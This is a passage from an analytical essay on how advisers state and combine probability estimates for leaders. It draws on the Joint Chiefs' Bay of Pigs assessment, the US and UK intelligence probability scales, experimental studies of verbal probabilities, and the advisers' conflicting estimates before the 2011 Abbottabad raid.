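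Kennedy's account supports the first half of this. He told Taylor's committee in May that some success had seemed fairly likely because exiles who could not hold the beach "could go into guerrillas", and that this had greatly influenced his thinking. The escape was plausible at Trinidad, which was close to the Escambray Mountains. But the mountains were eighty miles from the Bay of Pigs, beyond a swamp, and most of the men had never trained as guerrillas. Bates and Rosenbloom write that nobody pointed out the problem to Kennedy. But according to the State Department's summary, when he asked about the escape on 29 March, Richard Bissell, who ran the operation for the CIA, replied that a defeated force would have to be withdrawn. If so, Kennedy either missed the answer or failed to see how much it changed the plan.

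The best evidence for the CIA's assumption is a handwritten note by Allen Dulles, its director. Dulles explained that the planners had accepted restrictions they thought unwise because they felt that in a crisis "any action required for success would be authorized". Yet Kennedy had insisted in March that, whatever happened, American forces would not intervene. Warner thinks Bissell probably also expected an assassin to kill Castro before the exiles landed. The invasion budget paid for the assassination plot, but the officers planning the invasion did not know about it, according to the National Security Archive (2026), which posted the CIA's account of its work with the Mafia.

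Friedman calls the problem with the Chiefs' assessment "a simple matter of semantics". Gleijeses's explanation accounts for more of what happened, and much of the evidence for it is testimony given within weeks of the landing. The two explanations are compatible, but they suggest different remedies. If the Chiefs had written "30 percent", Kennedy could still have taken the other 70 percent to mean a guerrilla war in the hills, while Dulles took it to mean that the Marines would complete the operation.

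### Naming the outcome, the action, the date and the conditions

An estimate is specific enough if people who disagree about the policy would later agree on whether the event had happened. To meet that test, an adviser has to name the outcome, the action meant to produce it, a date, and the conditions on which the odds depend. The Chiefs might have written (the dates here are invented), "If the exiles land at Trinidad by 1 April, after the planned air strikes and with no American troops to follow, there is about a 30 percent chance that Castro will have lost power by 1 October."

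Anyone could check the *outcome*, Castro's loss of power, whereas "ultimate success" could mean anything from a secure beachhead to a new government. Naming the *action* ties the figure to Trinidad, so nobody can apply it to a landing at another beach. The *date* matters because the Chiefs wrote only of "timely" execution and "eventual" overthrow, so someone could have called the forecast correct even if Castro had fallen in 1975. Stating the *conditions* would have exposed the disagreement about American troops, because an official who expected Kennedy to send them would have had to object to the sentence or ask for a second figure.

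The adviser should then describe the remaining 70 percent, since a leader may care as much about how an operation fails as about whether it does. The chances that the exiles would escape to the hills, leave by sea or end up in Castro's prisons mattered at least as much to Kennedy as the chance of victory. The adviser should also say that the estimate no longer applies if the plan changes. When Kennedy moved the landing, someone should have withdrawn the February judgment and written a new one. The CIA's inspector general found that the agency had failed to keep policymakers properly informed of "the conditions considered essential for success".

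### Multiplying the steps

The plan needed several things to go right in turn. Suppose, using invented figures, that the exiles have a 70 percent chance of landing and holding the beachhead, that a large uprising then has a 60 percent chance of following, and that the uprising has a 50 percent chance of bringing Castro down. The chance of all three is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 21 percent. Each step has at least an even chance, so a leader who hears about them one at a time, perhaps from three different briefers, can easily conclude that the plan will probably work.

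Each figure after the first has to be the chance that a step succeeds if the earlier steps have succeeded. Suppose the planner asks for the chance of an uprising and the analysts answer 42 percent, because they have already allowed for a failed landing (0.7 × 0.6). If the planner multiplies by 0.7 again, he counts the risk of a failed landing twice, and the total falls to about 15 percent. People who work separately make this mistake easily, because "the chance of an uprising" can describe either figure.

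The multiplication also leaves out a second route to success that the Chiefs had named, follow-on forces. Suppose that if the beachhead holds but no uprising comes, American troops would have an 80 percent chance of removing Castro. An official who is sure that Kennedy will never send them stays at 21 percent. An official who is sure that he will send them adds 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 22 percent, for a total of 43 percent. The two agree about the beach, the Cuban public and the Cuban army, but one gives the plan about twice the other's chance of success. Writing out the steps would show them that they disagree only about whether Kennedy will send troops.

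A plan can't be more likely to succeed than any single thing it requires. In late February the Chiefs sent three officers to inspect the exiles in Guatemala. According to Bates and Rosenbloom, the officers put the odds against surprising Castro at about 85 to 15 and reported that the invasion would fail without surprise. Those two judgments limit the chance of success to about 15 percent, half of Gray's figure. The Chiefs nevertheless told Kennedy that the plan could be expected to achieve initial success.

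### Would a stated 30 percent have stopped the invasion?

An estimate of 30 percent probably would not have stopped the invasion by itself. McNamara understood that the Chiefs thought the plan was unlikely to work, but he still believed it was the best opportunity the United States would get to overthrow Castro. Kennedy was also under pressures that a low figure would not have removed. Guatemala wanted the exiles out by the end of April, and Dulles warned of a "disposal problem" if they came to the United States and talked about the operation. The rainy season was coming, and Castro would soon have Soviet jets. Whether 30 percent is good enough also depends on how much success is worth and how bad failure would be. A president who believed that a failed landing would turn into a guerrilla campaign could reasonably have accepted those odds.

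Kennedy also received more optimistic advice. Bissell told him that a quarter of the Cuban population would actively support the exiles. On 13 April Colonel Jack Hawkins, the Marine officer who was helping to prepare them, cabled that he had become more confident in their ability to win the first battles and overthrow Castro. By the State Department's account, this largely allayed Kennedy's remaining doubts. A ten-week-old percentage for a different beach would probably have carried less weight with him. He also went ahead despite open opposition from Senator William Fulbright, who spoke against the invasion at a meeting on 4 April where Kennedy's other advisers supported it.

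Still, the CIA could hardly have used "30 percent" as an endorsement in its briefing papers, and Kennedy would have had less reason to think the Chiefs were promising success. He might at least have asked what would happen in the other 70 percent of cases, and so learned earlier that the exiles could not escape to the mountains.

Two conditional figures might have influenced Kennedy more than one overall figure. He told Taylor's committee that he had thought control of the air important but not absolutely essential, and that he would have let the strikes go ahead if he had thought it essential. He felt the Chiefs could have warned him more forcibly that the plan would fail without it. He was explaining his own mistake a month later, and may have been too generous to himself. But if an adviser had given him one figure for the chance of success with the strikes and a much lower one without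 them, he would have known on the evening of 16 April what he was giving up. He had reserved the right to cancel the landing only up to 24 hours beforehand, and that deadline had passed, but he could still have let the strikes go ahead.

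## Choosing between words and percentages

After settling what the odds refer to, an adviser has to choose how to express them. The loosest way is free prose, such as the Joint Chiefs' "fair chance", where writers choose their own phrases and leave readers to interpret them. An organization can instead set a short scale of words and define each one as a band of percentages. The adviser can also print the percentages beside the word, or replace the word with a point estimate such as 70 percent or a range such as 60 to 80 percent.

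American and British intelligence agencies use fixed scales that match words for probability to ranges of percentages. Experiments suggest that many readers don't interpret the words as officially defined unless they can see the percentages.

### The American and British scales

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets out the American scale, a descendant of Kent's, in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), which applies to all American intelligence agencies. The British equivalent is the Probability Yardstick, in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

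| American terms | Band | British term | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | about 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | about 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | about 55–75% |
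| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | about 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | about 95% to just under 100% |

The American and British scales look alike, but a 40 percent chance of attack is "unlikely" on the American scale and "a realistic possibility" on the British one. A minister who read a report from each country could easily think that the allies disagreed. The British scale has a term for every multiple of five from 5 to 95 percent except 50. NATO uses a third definition of "likely", 60 to 90 percent, so an 85 percent chance is "likely" on its scale and "very likely" on the American one.

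Both governments try to make analysts use the listed terms. American analysts must use them when they express a likelihood in words, and may not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. British analysts who use other language about probability should explain what it means, according to the UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (PHIA is the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment).

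ODNI has amended its directive since 2015 to require annual training and change the role of its ombuds, but it has not changed the scale. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, a May 2026 paper by Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro for the research organization RAND, proposed forecasting methods as an addition to the existing directives. The British government published its current text on 24 March 2025 and had listed no later update by June 2026.

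### How readers interpret the words

Each person tends to use a word like "likely" fairly consistently, but people differ in what they mean by it. One person may take it to mean at least a 50 percent chance and another at least 75 percent, as *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* explains. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review of medical studies, found that interpretations of "very likely" averaged 84 percent but varied widely both between and within studies.

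The largest experiment tested how people read the word scale used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research. On that scale, "very likely" means more than 90 percent. Budescu and his colleagues showed eight sentences from the panel's reports to people in 17 languages and collected almost 11,000 valid responses (*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, 2016). In every sample, readers put the odds closer to 50 percent than the panel had intended. Most took "very likely" to mean about 70 percent, according to Fordham University, where Budescu teaches.

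Budescu's team gave some participants the panel's translation table and others the same sentences with the percentages printed beside the words. The second group's interpretations were closer to the official ones. They also varied less between languages, which would help a military alliance.

*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar experiment on the American intelligence scale. In it, 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian, read eight sentences from American intelligence reports, including a forecast that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. One group saw only the words. A second could click on a link to the official table, a third could hold the mouse over the word to see its percentages, and a fourth saw the percentages in brackets in the sentence.

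Participants then gave the lowest and highest percentages they thought the writers had in mind, along with their best estimate. The researchers compared each person's range with the official band. For example, the official band for "very unlikely" is 5 to 20 percent. If a participant took it to mean 1 to 15 percent, the two ranges would share 10 points out of a combined span of 19, an overlap of 53 percent.

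*On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) calls this scoring unfair to precise readers. The official band for "likely" is 55 to 80 percent, so a reader who takes it to mean 60 to 75 percent is correct but scores only 60 percent agreement. Mandel and Irwin rescored the answers so that any range entirely within the official band counted as full agreement.

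| What readers saw | Overlap, Wintle and colleagues | Overlap, Mandel and Irwin | Best figure inside the official band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 51% | 59% |
| Link to the table | 39% | 60% | 64% |
| Percentages on mouse-over | 40% | 60% | 65% |
| Percentages in the sentence | 66% | 82% | 82% |

The last column gives Wintle and colleagues' figures. On every measure, the lookup table helped a little and putting percentages in the sentence helped much more. One reason the table helped so little is that only 47 percent of the people with a link to it ever opened it, and those who did opened it for about two of the eight sentences on average. A president is hardly more likely to look up a table than volunteers in a study of probability words.

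People who read intelligence for a living might do better than these volunteers. In Wark's 1960s survey, most analysts roughly agreed on "probably". But experience with a scale does not guarantee agreement. Wintle and colleagues cite research in which weather forecasters who had learned to attach particular numbers to particular phrases still varied widely when the context changed.

Printing the official band carries its own risk. If an analyst writes that an attack next week is "likely (55–80 percent)", readers may take the bracket as the analyst's own range for this attack, when it only defines the word. Mandel and Irwin point out that the analyst might believe 75 to 85 percent, which straddles two official bands. Budescu's recommendations to the climate panel would reduce the problem by letting writers narrow the printed range when the evidence allows, as in "likely (65–75 percent)". Another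 solution is to drop the words and give only numerical ranges. Mandel and Irwin report a further experiment, with 1,202 participants and NATO's scale, in which numerical ranges alone also produced better agreement than words alone.

A writer who uses both a word and a percentage should probably put the percentage first. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes an experiment with the phrases "unlikely (20% chance)" and "20% chance (unlikely)". Putting the word first led more people to think of outcomes at or beyond the limit of what was possible. With the percentage first, answers fell fairly evenly on either side of the correct one.

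### What coarse bands cost in accuracy

Even if every reader understood the official words, an adviser who used them might still leave out some of what they knew. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) measured how much information is lost this way, using 888,328 forecasts from a tournament that an American intelligence research agency sponsored between 2011 and 2015. The 1,832 forecasters gave percentages on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a particular date.

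The researchers calculated the forecasters' Brier scores. A Brier score is the average squared gap between a probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 60 percent scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not. The researchers then rounded each forecast to the middle of its band and scored it again. On the American scale, 57 and 78 percent are both "likely", so both became 67.5 percent.

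They tried the official American bands and seven bands of equal width. They also tried three bands, to represent analysts who write only "low", "moderate" or "high confidence", and two, for those who write only "we assess" or "we believe". The table shows how much worse the average Brier score became with each set of bands.

| Forecasters | Official seven bands | Seven equal bands | Three bands | Two bands |
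|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Superforecasters were the top 2 percent of performers each year. For everyone else, using the official American bands reduced accuracy very little, and a critic of percentages could fairly cite that 0.7 percent loss. The loss was serious only when there were just two or three bands or when the forecaster was very good.

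The huge percentages in the bottom row are easy to misread. Rounding hurt superforecasters' accuracy most near 0 and 100 percent, where their original errors were often tiny. If a forecaster gives an event a 1 percent chance and it does not happen, the forecast scores 0.0001. Rounding it to the middle of the lowest of seven equal bands, about 7 percent, would make the score 0.005, which is fifty times worse, although both scores are excellent. The difference can still matter to a leader, who might accept a 1 percent risk of a wider war but refuse a 7 percent one.

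For forecasters as a whole, rounding the most extreme probabilities into equal bands slightly improved the median result, which fits the critics' complaint that people who give numbers tend to be too sure of them. Rounding forecasts in the middle of the scale made them worse.

The study has limits. Its forecasters were volunteers who made their predictions an average of 76 days before a question closed, and they judged only future events, not present facts. The method also assumes that readers take "likely" to mean exactly 67.5 percent. Real readers do not, so using words probably loses more accuracy in practice than the table shows.

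These results give advisers who dislike mathematics little reason to avoid percentages. Once the researchers allowed for overall accuracy, neither education nor skill with numbers predicted who could make use of finer distinctions. An hour's training in probability did help, and so did working in a team. Most forecasts were also round numbers rather than figures like 67 percent. About half were multiples of ten, and another quarter were other multiples of five.

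### The case for words

The CIA has traditionally objected to expressing probabilities as numbers. Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA military analyst who has taught intelligence analysis at the agency, explained why in WUSF's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words*, saying that a figure such as 67 percent suggests "a much greater degree of certainty than you ever want to convey". The British government gives a similar reason for using a scale of words, and adds that most intelligence judgments do not come from quantitative data.

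Pollack is right that "67 percent" sounds too precise, but a writer can show less precision with "about 70 percent" and still less with "60 to 80 percent." If the writer uses a word such as "likely" instead, readers have to guess how vague the judgment is.

Words are quicker to use than percentages, which helps when analysts give advice by email or telephone, as they often do. A percentage takes longer only because analysts have to decide on the figure, especially when several agencies have to agree. In an emergency it may be right to skip that step, provided the leader knows that nobody has worked out the odds.

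Habit is also an obstacle, though a Canadian trial suggests it can change. Between 2004 and 2011, an official named Barnes had his intelligence unit put a score out of ten beside its probability words, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". By his account, which Wintle and colleagues summarize, members resisted at first because the numbers might look scientifically calculated. They got used to the scores and began paying more attention to the judgments behind them.

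Words also hint at what to do. Wintle and colleagues describe a study in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when there was "some possibility" that it would work as when this was "quite uncertain", even though a separate group had assigned the two phrases the same numerical probability. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, likewise found that words conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than the probability, and that numbers did the reverse. Some leaders may welcome the hint. But under the American directive, analysts must not shape their assessments to advocate a policy, and an analyst who writes "some possibility of success" may be advocating one without noticing.

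Some officials may use vague words deliberately to mislead a leader. In two experiments, Thaler, Toma and Wang (2024, *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*) found that people passing on numerical estimates used words strategically to persuade. An official who wants a war and believes it has a 57 percent chance of success can truthfully call success "probable", let the leader imagine 75 percent, and deny afterwards that he misled anyone.

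People also seem to pass on numbers more accurately than words, which matters when an estimate goes through several briefers. Salmen, Dhami and Fiedler (2021) concluded this from research using messages from official documents. However, numbers do not reliably make an adviser more believable. In Collins and Mandel's experiments, using numbers made forecasters who had given an event a low probability more credible when they were wrong, but less credible when they were right.

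### Four bands instead of seven

The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick* proposes a simpler word scale. In it, a former American analyst who has written and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage used the official framework. Analysts mostly wrote just "likely" or "unlikely". The writer expects analysts to find the proposed scale's four bands easier and therefore to use them more often. "Unlikely" would mean under 30 percent and "possible" 30 to 50 percent, followed by "probable" and then "likely" at the top.

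This is one person's experience, but there is other evidence that analysts neglect the official terms. The American intelligence agencies' 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election included a seven-band scale of probability terms, but Friedman and colleagues pointed out that its key judgments used none of them.

The essay also predicts that broader bands would make analysts' judgments more accurate, but the rounding study gives little support for that. Friedman and colleagues did not test four bands. If the four were roughly equal in width, the loss of accuracy would probably fall between their results for seven equal bands and for three, which is 2 to 12 percent for forecasters as a whole and 40 to 236 percent for superforecasters. With the official scale, the losses were 0.7 percent for forecasters as a whole and 6.1 percent for superforecasters. The essay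 also exaggerates when it says analysts have to judge probabilities in steps of five percentage points, since only the two outermost official bands are that narrow and "likely" is 25 points wide.

The proposal would still improve on the habit of using only two bands, "likely" and "unlikely". But it would serve a war cabinet badly at the low end, because "unlikely" would cover both a 2 percent and a 28 percent chance that an air strike will bring a nuclear-armed ally into the war. Ranking "likely" above "probable" would also confuse anyone who had learned the American or British scale, where the two mean the same.

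When asked to use the new scale for the odds of a peace deal between Russia and Ukraine, ChatGPT answered "Possible (30–50%)". The percentages were the useful part, particularly since a model may not use "possible" as an analyst would. An analyst who finds seven bands too fussy can write a percentage rounded to the nearest five or ten, which needs no scale.

### One judgment written five ways

Suppose a staff thinks there is about a 70 percent chance that a neighboring army will attack by 30 June, and that the evidence could support anything from 60 to 80 percent.

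Staff who describe a risk in their own words might write, "There is a real danger of an attack by 30 June." The leader learns that the staff are worried, but not how likely they think an attack is. They could mean 20 percent or 80 percent, and two ministers at the same meeting may leave with different figures in mind.

On the American scale, the sentence becomes "An attack by 30 June is likely." Leaders who do not know the scale will interpret "likely" in their own way, and even those who do can infer only that the chance is between 55 and 80 percent. They cannot tell whether the staff thinks it is 56 percent or 79.

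Writing "An attack by 30 June is likely (55–80 percent)" shows every reader the range that "likely" covers, without a lookup table. But the leader may think the staff considered 55 percent plausible for this attack, when it did not.

"There is about a 70 percent chance of an attack by 30 June" gives the leader the staff's actual estimate. The leader can compare it with last week's figure, or with the probability at which calling up the reserves would be worthwhile. The leader cannot tell from the sentence how confident the staff are in the analysis behind it.

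"There is a 60 to 80 percent chance of an attack by 30 June" gives the range of probabilities the staff thinks the evidence supports. But a leader who wants to wait can plan for 60 percent, and one who wants to strike first can plan for 80. Adding "with 70 as our best estimate" would make either choice harder to defend.

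## Combining conflicting estimates and stating confidence: the bin Laden debate of 2011

A leader often hears several estimates of the same thing, and they can differ widely. In 2011, President Obama heard estimates ranging from 30 to 95 percent for the chance that Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, was living in the Abbottabad compound. His advisers used numbers, and everyone knew what the numbers referred to, so they avoided the main faults of the Joint Chiefs' paper on Cuba. Obama still found the discussion confusing because nobody had combined the figures for him.

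### The evidence and the estimates

The CIA found the compound by following a courier, Abu Ahmed al-Kuwaiti, whom detainees had linked to bin Laden. Michael Morell, then the agency's deputy director, listed the clues in CBS News' *Retired Admiral Bill McRaven and Michael Morell on the Raid*. The compound had walls 12 to 18 feet high and no telephone or internet connection. Its residents burned their trash and kept their children out of school. The courier and his brother had paid cash for it, though neither had a job. A third family lived there and never went out, and the number and ages of its children matched what the CIA expected of bin Laden's household. The agency also learned that the courier still worked for al-Qaeda, which made it less likely that he was sheltering a drug dealer. But no source had seen bin Laden there. Analysts watched a man they called "the pacer" walk in the grounds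 nearly every day but could not identify him.

In late 2010 the analysts told Obama there was a "high probability" that the courier was harboring bin Laden. Time's *How It Went Down* puts the CIA team's confidence that December at 60 percent. On the scale US intelligence uses today, "highly probable" starts at 80 percent, so if both accounts are right, the phrase probably sounded stronger than the estimate behind it.

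At a White House meeting in March, the leader of the CIA team hunting bin Laden put the probability at 95 percent, most people put it at about 80, Morell at 60, and a few as low as 40 or 30. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2013), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, take these figures from *The Finish*, a book by the journalist Mark Bowden.

Other accounts give narrower ranges. Time reported that officials told the president the likelihood was between 50 and 80 percent. In a Washington Post article quoted by emptywheel (2011), Bob Woodward wrote that several assessments were 60 to 80 percent, while Michael Leiter, the director of the National Counterterrorism Center, put the likelihood at about 40 percent. All these figures depend on memory. Nicholas Rasmussen, who took notes at the meetings for the White House, recalled in CTC Sentinel's *A View from the CT Foxhole* that the whole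 process used almost no paper.

The advisers disagreed even though they had seen the same intelligence. "We are all looking at the same things," Morell told Bowden, and he thought the differences came from past experience. Counterterrorism officers had found many targets in recent years and trusted their methods. Morell had taken part in the debate over Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, which American intelligence wrongly judged in 2002 to exist. According to Reason's *Osama Bin Laden Raid Launched Amidst Debate, Thin Evidence*, he told Bowden that the case for those weapons had been "much stronger" than the case for bin Laden being in Abbottabad. Leiter also brought up Iraq.

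Morell had good reason to lower his figure because of Iraq, but it is hard to say by how much. The Iraq error showed that the agency could build a persuasive circumstantial case for something false, but it was only one case, about a very different question. The counterterrorism officers had more cases to draw on, but people who have been right many times may stop looking for other explanations. Neither side had a true base rate. The closest substitute was the record of earlier leads on bin Laden, all of which had failed. Admiral William McRaven, who commanded the raid, once sent a helicopter 14,200 feet up into the Hindu Kush to follow one of them. Neither this evidence nor bin Laden's presence in the house settles whether 60 or 95 percent was the better estimate.

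### What the outside review added

CIA analysts had already listed every other explanation that fitted the evidence, and the head of the agency's counterterrorism center had asked four analysts from outside the center to review the file. The four thought bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound but were less sure than the analysts on the case.

In late April another group, a "red team" whose job was to challenge the prevailing view, spent 48 hours on the same question. Hickok (2014), in *The Decision in Favor of Operation Neptune Spear*, describes the team's three alternative explanations. The compound might belong to bin Laden but he might not be there at the time, it might house a different al-Qaeda leader, or the courier might have left al-Qaeda and gone to work for a criminal. The team found the first explanation the most convincing. Its members put the chance that bin Laden was there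 at 40 to 60 percent.

The review produced no new evidence, but it did set out what Obama might find if the CIA was wrong. This mattered because raiding an empty house would be a very different failure from raiding one with another al-Qaeda commander in it. The review also gave him one more range, days before he had to decide. McRaven recalled Leiter telling the president that the chance bin Laden was there was "anywhere between 60% and 40%". When McRaven heard 40%, he thought the mission was off. He had focused on the lower end of the range, although it also included odds better than even.

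### What "fifty-fifty" referred to

Obama complained that the discussion had given him "not more certainty but more confusion". At the last full meeting, on 28 April, he said, "In the end, it's fifty-fifty that he's there." The next morning he ordered the raid. A few days after the raid, he told a television interviewer that it had been "a 55/45 situation", The Washington Times reported. "55/45" sounds more like a rough estimate, though it is hard to rule out Kay and King's view that he was only admitting he did not know.

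Obama's estimate of 50 percent was the chance that bin Laden was in the compound, not the chance that the raid would work. McRaven treated the two questions separately. He thought there was at least a 60 percent chance that bin Laden was there, but said this was nearly irrelevant to his plan, because his men would assault the compound the same way whoever was inside. After three weeks of rehearsals, he told Obama that his men could carry out the raid. The raid could succeed only if bin Laden was there, so on Obama's estimate its overall chance of success was at most 50 percent.

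Other near-even figures from the same discussions referred to different things. Hillary Clinton, the secretary of state, called it "a 51–49 call". In the extracts from Obama's memoir reproduced in *Obama was ‘50-50’ certain about OBL’s presence in Abbottabad* (Ahmad, 2020), she was weighing whether to launch the raid at all, including the danger of a clash with Pakistan's army. Robert Gates, the defense secretary, remembered Obama saying "It's a 50/50 crapshoot any way you look at it," according to Perry's *Lessons from the Osama bin Laden raid*. That remark could refer to bin Laden's presence, the raid, or both. An aide who wrote down only the numbers would have concluded that the president and Clinton agreed on the odds, although they were answering different questions.

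Even a statistic from real missions can combine uncertainty about whether the target is present with uncertainty about whether the raid would succeed if he is. Hickok reports that under McRaven the share of missions in Afghanistan and Iraq that captured or killed their target rose from 35 percent to more than 80 percent. By that measure, a mission also fails if the target is absent. Multiplying the 80 percent by the chance that bin Laden was in the house would therefore count the risk of his absence twice.

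The advisers' votes also depended on more than their estimates of whether bin Laden was at the compound. Gates opposed the raid at the final meeting mainly because he feared losing Pakistan's help with the war in Afghanistan, though he changed his mind soon afterwards. Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, supported the raid because he trusted the men who would carry it out and because only a raid could prove that bin Laden was dead.

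### Turning a range into one figure

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a leader who has to choose now can always treat a range of probabilities as a single figure. In their example, two urns look identical, but one has 40 percent red marbles and the other has 80 percent. Someone who picks an urn at random and draws a marble has a ½ × 0.40 + ½ × 0.80 = 60 percent chance of getting a red one. The same calculation applies to an adviser who finds estimates of 40 and 80 percent equally believable. If he then says 50 percent, he contradicts himself by treating the lower estimate as more believable. If he finds the higher estimate twice as believable, it is as if there were two urns with 80 percent red marbles and one with 40 percent, and the answer is 67 percent.

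Many people resist this because they dislike betting on odds they do not know. Daniel Ellsberg, an economist who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, showed that this dislike leads to a contradiction. Most people will pay more to bet on an urn that they know is half red and half black than on one with an unknown mixture of the two colors. When red wins, this preference implies that they think fewer than half the marbles in the unknown urn are red. But they have the same preference when black wins, which implies that they think fewer than half are black, and both cannot be true.

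Caution about unknown odds also distorts estimates, sometimes downward and sometimes upward. An analyst afraid of sending soldiers to an empty house will understate the chance that bin Laden is there, and one afraid of missing a terrorist plot will overstate the chance of an attack. The leader then has to guess how much fear has changed each estimate. Friedman and Zeckhauser want analysts to report the odds as they see them and leave the leader to decide how much risk to take.

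Friedman and Zeckhauser's argument is weakest where it moves from "I cannot tell which estimate is better" to giving both equal weight. People who defend ranges as an honest expression of ignorance reject that step. Equal weighting can also produce serious errors near zero, as Friedman and Zeckhauser themselves point out. If "remote" means anything from 0 to 10 percent, the midpoint is 5 percent, which grossly exaggerates the chance of something like a North Korean nuclear attack in the near future. But the argument is convincing for the odds that bin Laden was in the compound. Obama had to act as if some figure were right, and the analysts were in a better position than he was to choose it.

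They also argue that Obama chose badly when he settled on 50 percent. To reach that figure by averaging the estimates of 95, 80, 60 and 40 percent, he would have had to give the 40 nearly three-quarters of the weight and divide the rest equally among the others. They consider the 40 the least credible of the four because it came from a red team told to be skeptical. They suspect that he leaned toward caution or that, like many people facing a confusing question, he defaulted to 50 percent.

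This criticism is only partly fair. According to Hickok's dates, the red team began work on 25 April, but somebody had already given a figure of 30 or 40 percent in March, so that estimate cannot have been the team's. Obama also said "fifty-fifty" at a meeting where he had just heard the team's range, which had a midpoint of 50. He may have trusted the newest opinion because it came from people who had not spent years on the hunt. But they had studied the case for only two days and had found nothing new, so their view was a weak reason to set aside everyone else's.

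### Two ways to average

The simplest way to pool estimates is to average them. The average of 95, 80, 60 and 40 percent is 68.75, or about 69 percent.

The other common method averages the *odds*, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not. A probability of 95 percent is odds of 19 to 1, because 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19. The other three estimates are odds of 4, 1.5 and 0.67 to 1. Multiplying the four together gives 76, and the fourth root of 76 is about 2.95. Odds of 2.95 to 1 are a probability of 2.95 ÷ 3.95, or about 75 percent. Statisticians call this averaging the log-odds, because averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting back to odds gives the same answer.

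Averaging the log-odds gives more influence to people who are nearly certain. If the CIA team leader had said 99 percent instead of 95, the plain average would have risen by one point, to 70. The log-odds average would have risen by seven, to 82, because odds of 99 to 1 are more than five times odds of 19 to 1. This extra influence is useful when the person who is nearly certain knows something the others do not, but dangerous when that person is overconfident or has exaggerated to get the raid approved.

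Everyone in the Abbottabad debate had the same evidence, and the highest estimate came from someone who had devoted years to the case. The plain average therefore seems the safer choice, although the difference between 69 and 75 percent would change few decisions.

Neither method has to count everyone equally. Giving the lowest estimate half weight, as a rough correction for a skeptic's bias, raises the average from 69 to 73 percent. Giving the team leader half weight as well, in case he had become attached to his own theory, brings it back to 69. A plain average of the figures also ignores how many people gave each one. If one adviser in ten had said 95, six had said 80, one had said 60 and two had said 40, the average would have been about 72. Several reasonable choices thus give about 70 percent, and only a rather unusual one would give 50.

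### Shared and separate evidence

An average of several estimates can be much too cautious when the analysts have different information. Friedman and Zeckhauser describe two analysts who both start with a 5 percent chance that a state will attack its neighbor this year. One learns that the state has been secretly importing huge quantities of arms and raises her estimate to 30 percent, while the other learns that its air force has held large unannounced exercises and raises his to 40 percent. The average is 35 percent, but someone who knew both facts should put the chance above 40 percent.

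The size of the correction depends on how independent the two pieces of evidence are. The arms imports raised the first analyst's odds from 0.053 to 0.43, a factor of about 8, and the exercises raised the second analyst's odds by a factor of nearly 13. If the two signs are fully independent, both factors apply to the starting odds, and 0.053 × 8.14 × 12.67 gives odds of about 5.4 to 1, or 84 percent. If the state bought the arms for the exercises, the two reports partly describe the same activity, and the correct probability is lower. In either case, the analysts should show each other their evidence and estimate again rather than leave the leader to do the arithmetic.

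Forecasters call moving a pooled figure away from 50 percent in this way *extremizing*. It would have been a mistake at Abbottabad because the advisers had all read about the same walls, the same courier and the same pacing man. Someone who started from even odds and treated the four estimates as independent evidence would have multiplied their odds to get 76 to 1, or almost 99 percent. A fifth person reading the same file and agreeing would suggest that the others had not misread it, but would add no evidence about who was in the house.

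When several agencies agree on an estimate, leaders should first ask whether they have separate sources. If three agencies each say 70 percent but all rely on one informant, the combined estimate should stay at 70. If one agency has seen only an informant's report, another only an intercepted call and the third only a photograph, the combined estimate should probably be well above 70.

### One figure, with the disagreement behind it

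Friedman and Zeckhauser propose that analysts combine their estimates before they brief the president. Each analyst should have the same evidence and write down a personal estimate. The group, or a "synthesizer" who has made no estimate, should then judge how credible each estimate is and report a single figure.

People who know that their estimates will be averaged have a reason to exaggerate. Friedman and Zeckhauser suspect that the 95 percent estimate may have been exaggerated to sway the president. But they argue that colleagues can spot exaggeration and discount it, and that the same temptation exists when a president does the averaging in his head. Both points are true, but the temptation to exaggerate is another reason to use the plain average, since exaggeration moves it less.

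A single combined figure can also hide disagreement that the leader needs to know about. When Obama asked why Morell's number was so much lower than the team leader's, Morell explained what Iraq had taught him about circumstantial evidence. In their later article *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser note that, by Morell's account, this exchange did a lot to frame the president's choice. If Obama had seen only the combined figure of 69 percent, he would have had no reason to ask. Analysts should therefore report the combined figure first, then the spread and the main reason for it.

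### What "confidence" is supposed to mean

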